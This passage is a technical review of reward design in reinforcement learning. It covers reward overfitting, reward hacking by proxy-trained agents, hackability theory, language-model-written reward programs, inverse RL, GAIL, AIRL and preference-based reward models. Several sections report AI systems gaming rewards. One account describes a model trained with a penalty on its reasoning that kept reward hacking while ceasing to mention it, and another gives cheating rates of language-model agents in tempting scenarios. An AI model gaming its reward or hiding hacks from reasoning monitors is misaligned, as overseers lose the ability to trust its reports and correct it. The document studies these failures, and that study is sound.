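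P20 tried the reward function [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave only 1,031.

The figure of 15 in 22 comes from a lenient test, which counts a participant as having overfitted after one bad result out of three. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had overfitted. Neither test uses the algorithm and settings the participant chose, so a reward that counts as overfitted could still have been a sensible choice for the agent the participant was asked to train.

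Overfitting matters more in comparisons between algorithms, as Knox and colleagues warned. If researchers remove one component of an algorithm and the score drops, the component may be useful, or the reward may suit the complete version better. Booth and colleagues suggest defining two rewards, one to state the task and one as a setting of the learner, and judging every algorithm by the first.

These results come from one small domain in which the researchers knew the true task metric. Nobody can write that metric down for driving, so the researchers could not run their checks there. A reward of four numbers also leaves little room for shaping compared with the eight weighted terms of Lunar Lander. Experts who misjudge four numbers would probably not do better with eight, but the study does not test that.

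### Reward hacking and stronger agents

The classic example of reward hacking comes from a boat-racing video game. In 2016 Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained to play the game with points as its reward. It earned them by circling to collect power-ups instead of following the track. The circling bicycle of 1998 had failed in much the same way. In both cases the reward was a *proxy*, a stand-in for the true reward the designer had in mind.

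*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied when to expect such failures. Pan and colleagues built nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. Then they made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly, at a size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

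The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road. The true reward includes the average commute time, and the proxy replaces it with the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second. If it stays put, 20 travel at 30 and one at 0, for an average of 28.6. Blocking the slip road therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

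Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxy rewards into three kinds. Four had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a fall in true reward. Another four measured the wrong thing, such as speed in place of commute time, or left something out, and three of these led to a fall. The last proxy measured traffic speed only near the merge, and true reward fell there too. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a designer should worry about missing or substituted terms before fine-tuning weights.

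The tally also depends on how an agent becomes more capable. The Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement counts as harmless when the network grows, but training on it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and not shooting. Larger networks trained on it scored higher on the true reward because the plane survived longer and passed more checkpoints, but some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level and collected the proxy reward without flying.

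The researchers chose the faults, so five in nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. The sudden drops are more informative. In most of the cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer who watched a small agent and saw both scores rise would have approved the proxy. Trial and error tests a reward only against the agents available at the time, so the reward may need to be tested again with a stronger agent.

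Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to grow with capability unless someone took countermeasures. Tests of recent language models suggest that countermeasures can work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the safety company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios that tempt them to fool the scoring or cross a boundary. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, did so in 0.8 per cent of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 per cent. But the tests covered only finished models, so they don't show what the same models would learn if someone trained them further on a faulty reward.

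### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be wrong and still safe. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then look like progress and be a step backwards. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no improvement on it can ever lower the true return.

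Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

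The proxy that ignores kitchens was safe when the robot's behavior was deterministic, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 1, but the proxy gives it 0. Cleaning the attic with a probability of one half has an expected reward of 0.5 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy above the kitchen policy, although the kitchen policy has the higher true reward.

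Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. Either the two rewards rank all policies identically, as they do after potential-based shaping, or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

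$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Random policies allow small changes to these counts in every direction the environment permits. Unless the two sums always rise and fall together, some direction raises one and lowers the other.

The result holds even among only those policies that already score well on the proxy. If the set of policies is finite, however, the result no longer applies, and at least one interesting unhackable pair of reward functions always exists. In these environments, there are only finitely many policies without randomness, which is why the robot with fixed habits could have a safe proxy.

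The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because its definition is so strict. A proxy counts as hackable if a single bad pair of policies exists, even if the true loss is tiny or training would never move from one to the other. Nearly every useful reward function is hackable by that standard, so the standard can't help a designer choose between two of them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) uses a more practical threshold, counting an optimised policy as reward hacking only if its true return falls below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving. By that definition, the car stuck on the slip road is reward hacking, but a slightly imperfect merge is not.

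### A penalty that reached the wrong text

A reward can also go wrong when a sensible rule is applied to the wrong input. Modern language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to spot cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. A model could then avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by not writing about them.

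*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's safety report. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

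A designer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

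## Can language models write the reward function instead?

In a simulator, a language model that can write code can carry out the trial and error of reward design by itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the system that much of the later work builds on. Eureka takes a short description of the task, the source code of the environment without its reward function, and a function $F$ that scores a trained policy. It then searches for

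$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} F\big(A(R)\big)$$

Here $R$ is a reward program, $A(R)$ is the policy from training on it, and $F$ is the task metric. The agent trains on $R$, and the search uses $F$ only to decide which $R$ to keep.

### Eight programs for one button

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, shows one round of Eureka on a Meta-World task in which an arm has to press a button. The language model first wrote eight reward programs, all of which passed an automatic code check. Eureka then trained a separate policy on each program for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts, and the worst never did. Eureka kept only the program used to train the best policy. That program adds up terms such as *reach*, *press* and *center*. Eureka gave the language model a record of how each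 term had changed during training, and the model used it to write a revised program from which the next round could start.

The best program could be told from the worst only by training policies with them, not by checking the code, so the method takes a lot of computation. In the original experiments, GPT-4 wrote 16 programs a round for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, which meant training as many as 400 policies for one task. By comparison, the practitioners Booth and colleagues studied had tried about four rewards each.

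Eureka's rewards matched or beat the ones that the tasks' designers had written by hand on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83 per cent). Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to teach a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which should have favoured those rewards. However, the human designers did not get 400 training runs to improve their rewards. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, warns that comparisons often leave out the computation used in the search. For example, if a method tries 20 rewards for 10,000 steps each and then trains its final policy in 100,000 steps, it has used 300,000 steps, and a hand-written reward should get the same number.

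### How often does a generated reward fail?

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counted failures among the reward functions that Eureka generated for 20 tasks with a simulated pair of robot hands. In 21.2 per cent of cases, the reward gave no useful learning signal, and both the agent's reward and its success rate stayed near zero. In another 10.4 per cent, the agent gamed the reward. For URDP, a later method that tunes the reward weights more systematically, the figures were 12.6 and 4.7 per cent.

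Both kinds of failure came from reward terms that sound sensible. For lifting a pot, a language model added a reward for the pot's upward speed, which fluctuated so much during contact that the agent learned nothing from it. For opening a pair of scissors, it added a reward for the scissors being open, and the agent held them slightly open to collect that reward for the rest of the attempt.

These percentages describe the programs that Eureka generated, which may not be the ones it returns. Both failures keep the success rate low, so Eureka will discard a program with either one as long as another in the batch does better. The percentages therefore mostly measure wasted training, and they don't count agents that pass the success check in a way nobody wanted.

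Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the waste by finding out in advance which terms matter. They trained policies on 14 of the tasks under many different reward weights, and fitted a graph of which physical quantities affect success. They then gave the language model the graph and told it to assign zero weight to any term that had no path to success. On the six remaining tasks, it wrote 16 programs in a single round, and the average success rate was 0.85, comparable to that of methods that revise over several rounds. When the language model had to guess the graph from the task description and its general knowledge, the average was 0.09.

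Those experiments took 4,200 training runs. A five-round search with 16 programs a round takes 80 runs per task, and the new method takes 16. If all runs use the same amount of compute, the new method would have to be used on about 66 new tasks to save as much compute as the experiments used. Yang and colleagues also don't report matching failure rates for their own method.

### Where does the score come from?

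Eureka can discard a gamed reward only because $F$ exposes it. The Bird's-Eye View paper calls a method *supervised* if it sees the benchmark's score during the search, and *unsupervised* if it does not. Eureka is supervised, and its score for the button task comes from Meta-World's success check, which a person wrote. Eureka thus turns a measure of success into a reward that an agent can learn from, but it assumes that the measure exists and is right. Knox and colleagues found that nobody has such a measure for driving. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) makes the same assumption outside robotics, defining its task as finding the reward whose policy scores highest on a given fitness function.

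The dependence can go further than a success check. Three of the four groups of tasks in the Bird's-Eye View experiments have no success flag that the search could use. On those tasks, the supervised methods ranked their candidates and picked the winner in each round by the *reference reward*, the hand-written reward function that comes with the environment. The language model never saw that function's code.

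An unsupervised method needs another way to judge its results. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks, trains a policy on each candidate reward, and gives the model videos of the result. The model scores every subtask and explains what went wrong, and RDA uses this feedback to revise the reward.

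One of their tasks asks a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. Eureka's robot threw the package. RDA's first successful robot leaned on the package with its torso, which passed the success check. The vision-language model detected that the hands were barely touching the package, and the revised reward gave credit for forward motion only when both hands made contact.

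Across four such humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instruction, Eureka 0.47 and the hand-written rewards 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA's success rate is lower than Eureka's on some tasks. A larger concern is that the scores for following instructions came from another vision-language model, GPT-4.1. If it misses the same mistakes as GPT-5, which steered the search, the evaluation would not catch them.

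### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Published methods differ in their language models, training budgets and feedback, so it is hard to tell which ideas matter. Bird's-Eye View introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that expresses each method as a list of settings for one shared program. It implements 14 methods and compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and nearly every search trained 40 policies, one for each of eight reward programs in each of five rounds.

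REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and recombines the good ones, did best on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA came first. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. CARD, the method from the earlier drawer-opening example, used only a tenth as many training steps as the others. It did worse, but by less than one might expect with so little training.

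The researchers then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD where they applied. Only four clearly helped across nine tasks:

| Design choice | What it does |
|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | Judges the policy from the moment in training when its own reward was highest |
| Summarised feedback | Gives the language model a summary of the results |
| Task success as the score | Ranks rewards by whether their policies succeed |
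| Four-turn history | Shows the language model the last four turns of the exchange |

The third is available only to someone who already has a success check. Feedback on each term of the reward, the central idea of Eureka's revision step, was among the choices with no clear benefit. Ma and colleagues had found that scores on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6 per cent on average without it. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, because the two studies used different tasks and language models, and the BIRD experiments did not vary the language model.

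Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. In a separate test of Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks, with 16 programs per task, revising one program 16 times worked about as well as writing all 16 at once on seven of the tasks. Revision helped on three harder tasks, including opening a drawer. The gains were probably limited because most of the programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, much as a person would.

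To see how much simple design choices could help, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The best one, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA, such as having the language model describe its idea before writing the code and keeping the current best reward until a new one beats it. ERA-S differs from ERA-U only in ranking candidates by the reference reward instead of a vision-language model's rating.

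In an overall ranking that treated every pair of runs on a task as a match, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task used during development, so their ranking did not depend on having been fitted to those tasks. The researchers expect further search to find recipes better than both. More elaborate designs continue to appear, such as *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gives language models separate roles for exploring new rewards, refining them cautiously and recombining the best. BIRD's results suggest testing such additions one by one, on tasks other than those that inspired them.

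### High scores and strange behaviour

The ranking depends on benchmark scores, so two BIRD researchers also watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, without knowing which method had produced the policy.

| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating of completion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
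| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care of a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, 9 of the 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, but the robots flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning might be the cause, so they wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much reward. The fault was therefore in the hand-written reference reward, since maximising it did not discourage such behaviour.

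There were only two raters, both of whom worked on the project, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. But the result for the humanoids is fairly clear, since 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

The most worrying case came from Assistax, where a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, which includes terms for contact force. Yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

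Watching a video would not reliably catch this either. On Assistax, the human raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did, because the camera often did not show whether the tool was touching the patient. A vision-language model given the same images has the same problem. On high-scoring policies, the ratings from BIRD's judge also differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of that gap may be due to flaws in the benchmark. But if the judge cannot tell a good policy from a very good one, its ratings stop being useful for guiding an unsupervised search once the policies are good.

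### What is left for the designer

Revising reward programs can now be automated. The BIRD experiments ran about 1,500 searches, and no person had to write or adjust the reward programs. In tasks where success can be checked reliably, such as pressing a button, automation removes much of the work that made writing rewards by hand slow.

Checking whether the result is what was wanted has not been automated to the same degree as writing the reward. A hand-written success check also has to be more reliable than before, because a search tries dozens or hundreds of rewards against it and keeps whichever scores highest. If a vision-language model replaces the check, the evaluation depends on what the model can see and how well it judges. In the BIRD study, the judge scored clips in which the camera hid the outcome, and people had to notice this and render the clips again. They also found incorrect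 task descriptions.

A person can instead judge the results. Ma and colleagues tried this with a humanoid learning to run. Someone watched each version and described what to change, and the language model revised the reward. Twenty people who had not been involved then compared the result with the runner from Eureka's automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, which had a safer and more stable gait. It was also slightly slower, so a search that ranked runners by speed would have rejected it.

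## How does an agent learn a reward and then optimise it?

Eureka used a person's comments to rewrite reward code, whereas a two-stage method fits a reward model directly to the human data. The fitting method depends on the type of data. Demonstrations raise the most basic difficulty, because they show what an expert did but not what the expert was trying to achieve.

### Many rewards explain the same expert

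Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. They began by working out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, which always contains more than one reward.

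Suppose the drawer has only two states, shut and open. Pulling leaves it open and pushing leaves it shut, whatever state it was in before, and the expert always pulls. The reward depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general condition for this kind of reward: the expert's action must lead to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. Here both states offer the same two moves with the same results, so their values differ only by the reward received on the spot:

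$$V(\text{open}) - V(\text{shut}) = R(\text{open}) - R(\text{shut})$$

Any reward function that gives at least as much reward for an open drawer as for a shut one is therefore consistent with the expert's behaviour. The last column below shows what happens at a discount factor of 0.9 if the agent later loses 10 points for opening the drawer, perhaps because it has become stiff.

| R(shut) | R(open) | Best behaviour now | Best behaviour if opening costs 10 |
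|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Pull | Leave it shut |
| 0 | 100 | Pull | Pull |
| −5 | −4 | Pull | Leave it shut |
| 0 | 0 | Anything | Leave it shut |

A reward of zero everywhere fits the expert's behaviour because it gives every policy the same return, which makes them all optimal. The other three rewards lead to the same behaviour on the original drawer but different behaviour on the stiff one, which the expert never faced.

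Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some differences between rewards, including scale and potential-based shaping, never change the best policy. Many others do, but perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached, so more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. They show that if an expert follows the soft version of reinforcement learning, watching that expert under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward. A shaping term contains the discount factor, so one that leaves behaviour unchanged at a discount factor of 0.9 will generally change it at 0.5.

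### Choosing the least committed explanation

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how taxi drivers choose routes. They described each route by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that a policy with the same average feature totals as the expert earns the same return under every such weighted sum. The policy therefore does as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, even if the true weights are never identified.

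Many policies can match the expert's features, though. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random of them because it adds no preferences beyond those the data require. On a road network, where a turn always leads to the same place, this makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The zero reward now predicts that all routes are equally likely, which the data can contradict. The model can also fit imperfect drivers, because it gives poor routes a low probability instead of ruling them out.

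As an objective over reward and policy, the principle reads

$$\max_r\;\min_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi)$$

where the first two terms are expected returns and $H(\pi)$ is the randomness of the policy. For a fixed reward, the inner step is soft reinforcement learning, since the policy maximises its return plus its entropy. The outer step then looks for the reward that puts the expert as far ahead of that policy as possible. The usual algorithm is a loop:

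1. Start with any reward, such as zero.
2. Solve the soft reinforcement learning problem for that reward.
3. Compare the expert's average features with the policy's, and raise the weight of whatever the expert does more.
4. Repeat until the features match.

In an invented example, a driver can reach the airport by motorway or local roads and chooses the motorway on 80 per cent of trips. The only weight is the reward for taking the motorway, and each round changes it by twice the difference between the driver's and the policy's share of motorway trips.

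| Round | Reward for motorway | Policy takes motorway | Gap to driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 0.60 | 65% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0.91 | 71% | 9 points |
| 4 | 1.08 | 75% | 5 points |
| Limit | 1.39 | 80% | 0 |

In this example the objective rises from −0.69 to −0.50. It equals the average log-probability that the policy gives to the driver's choices, and Gleave and Toyer show that this equality holds in general. The same loop can therefore train a neural network as the reward, although the feature-matching argument then no longer applies.

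The taxi study used GPS records from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The figure was 77.3 per cent for a model that chose each turn with probability proportional to the exponential of its ordinary Q-value.

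That last model goes wrong when routes branch unevenly. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first turn. Choosing turn by turn gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The probabilities differ because the maximum-entropy model uses the soft value, which rises with the number of good options a turn leaves open.

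The original formula overvalues risky choices when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a safe road always gives 6. Averaging the exponentials and taking the logarithm values the shortcut at about 9.3, well above the safe road, although its expected reward is only 5. Ziebart's later version, *maximum causal entropy*, includes only the randomness in the agent's own choices, so it correctly values the shortcut at 5. Researchers still extend it, for example to large populations of interacting agents in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

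Solving the reinforcement learning problem takes one line of arithmetic for the airport driver, but it can take a full training run for a robot, and the problem must be solved again in every round of the loop. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that need less computation because they do only one round of policy improvement before updating the reward again. Such loops are hard to tune.

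### A classifier in place of the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned the need to learn a reward when the aim is only to imitate the expert. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction on the reward, produces a policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. Their method, GAIL, aims to match those frequencies without first doing inverse reinforcement learning.

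It trains a discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the agent. (Ho and Ermon label the two sides the other way round, which changes only the notation.) The agent then receives the reward

$$r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

Another common choice is $\log D(s,a) - \log(1 - D(s,a))$. If the discriminator is perfect and sees equal amounts of data from both sides, its output depends only on how often each side visits a given state and action:

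| Expert's visits per visit by the agent | D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.10 |

Both formulas give a higher reward to behaviour that the expert shows more often than the agent does. As the agent changes, the discriminator trains on its new behaviour, which changes the rewards. Each round updates the discriminator and the policy by one small step each, so GAIL doesn't have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem between discriminator updates.

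Ho and Ermon's algorithm alternates between fitting a model and optimising a policy against the model's output, which makes it a two-stage method, although they describe it as learning a policy directly. On most of the simulated walking and running tasks they tested, the policy almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. The experts were policies trained on hand-written rewards, so these tests measured imitation on tasks that already had a reward function.

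GAIL leaves no usable reward behind. Once the agent matches the expert, a perfect discriminator can only guess, and it outputs 0.5 for everything.

### Recovering a reward that outlives the training

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own action probabilities into the formula:

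$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Only $f$ has to be learned. With this $D$, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$, which is a reward plus the entropy bonus of soft reinforcement learning. Training the policy to maximise this quantity therefore amounts to solving the inner problem of the maximum-entropy objective with $f$ as the reward.

The learned $f$ still depends on the original environment. When the agent matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 and $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which is $Q - V$ in the soft version. So $f$ rewards the agent for doing what the expert did. If someone reverses the arm's controls, so that the command that used to open the drawer now shuts it, $f$ still rewards the old command and the agent shuts the drawer.

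AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward for the state and a shaping term of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell had studied:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The shaping term can account for whatever depends on the environment, so that $g$ describes the goal. If the controls are reversed, $g$ still rewards an open drawer, and a newly trained policy would learn the new command. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if actions have predictable results, the states are sufficiently connected, and the true reward depends only on the state.

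That last condition restricts the reward to states, so it excludes any preference about actions, such as using less force. This restriction can hurt imitation. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running creature, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward, slightly above the expert's 1,811. With a state-only reward it scored 892, below a random policy's 988. The drop was much smaller on the other three tasks.

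### Learning what success looks like

A classifier trained on examples of success also needs examples of failure. The simplest approach is to collect the failures once, from a random policy, and then keep the classifier fixed. During training, the agent reaches states unlike either set of examples, and the classifier may mistake some of them for success.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) instead keep retraining the classifier in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE). VICE labels the success examples 1 and the states that the current policy visits 0. If the agent exploits states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes, those states become new examples of failure. The policy then trains on the updated classifier's output, using the same discriminator and reward formula as AIRL.

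Although the agent's own successes are labelled 0, the classifier still ranks success above failure if it trains on equal numbers of each label, as Liu recommends. Suppose every success example shows an open drawer, and the agent has the drawer open a fraction $q$ of the time. The classifier's ideal output for an open drawer is then $1/(1+q)$, which falls from 0.91 when $q$ is 0.1 to 0.5 when the agent always succeeds. A shut drawer scores 0 for as long as the agent still visits that state.

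Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with a sparse reward given for actually reaching the goal. The tasks were steering a point through a maze, making a four-legged "ant" crawl to a spot 3 metres away, and pushing an object with an arm. The numbers are final distances from the goal, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
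|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant barely left its starting point. VICE beat the true signal on two tasks, probably because its classifier gives some reward to states that resemble success, while the true signal gives them none. The ant's results with the true signal varied widely between runs, so the size of VICE's advantage is uncertain.

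The designer still has to decide what the examples mean, because VICE can train an agent to succeed at every step or at least once. In a test with hand-written success probabilities, Half-Cheetah's average distance from its target was about the same with both objectives, but its closest approach was 0.97 with the at-least-once objective and 2.01 with the every-step objective. The basic method also needs an action with every success example. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) calls these actions unnatural for a user to provide, and extends VICE to work without them.

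### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison carries less information than a demonstration, but it can concern behaviour that no expert would ever show. Turning comparisons into rewards requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all methods use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each clip $A$ a total reward $R(A)$ and sets

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(B) - R(A)\big)}$$

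If clip A has a total reward of 3 and clip B has 1.5, the exponentials are 20.1 and 4.5, and the model predicts that a person will prefer A 20.1 / (20.1 + 4.5), or 82 per cent, of the time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to the recorded choices. Each choice adds a loss of $-\log P$, which is 0.20 if the person preferred A and 1.70 if the person preferred B. In *PrefMoE* (2026), as in much earlier work, a tie counts as half a vote for each clip. Because the person judges only whole clips, the model has to infer from many comparisons which moments should receive the reward.

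Adding 100 to both totals would not change the prediction, so a raw score of 3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, whether its probabilities are calibrated, and how a policy trained on it behaves. The last test matters because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the model learns to compare behaviours but is then used to train an agent, and this mismatch can lead to worse policies.

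For language models, the standard pipeline starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and has trained further on good example answers. It writes several answers to each prompt, people compare them, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

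where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer with a reward of 2 has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, so the answer counts as 1.7. An answer with a reward of 1.8 whose probability has not changed would now score higher.

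The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. It also includes the entropy bonus from soft reinforcement learning, since $-\beta\log\pi$ rewards randomness. The remaining part, $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, rewards answers to which the starting model gives high probability.

### Why keep a separate reward?

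The best argument for learning a reward first is that it describes the goal separately from the movements that achieve it, so people can inspect it. Ziebart and colleagues converted their learned weights into seconds, which gave a time penalty for each kind of turn and road, plus 1.4 seconds for every road segment. A taxi driver could look at those numbers and disagree with them. A neural network has no such list of weights to read, but people can still check its scores on chosen examples for mistakes.

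The reward can also apply to situations the demonstrations do not cover. The taxi weights do not depend on the destination, so they can rank routes to places that no driver in the data visited. Similarly, Chen and colleagues chose to learn an explicit reward because a Q-function depends on both the goal and how one environment works, so it may be wrong when the environment changes.

A reward learned with AIRL can train a new policy even after the agent's body changes. Fu and colleagues used AIRL to learn a reward from a simulated ant that ran on four legs, then disabled two of the legs and trained a new policy on the same reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that nobody had demonstrated.

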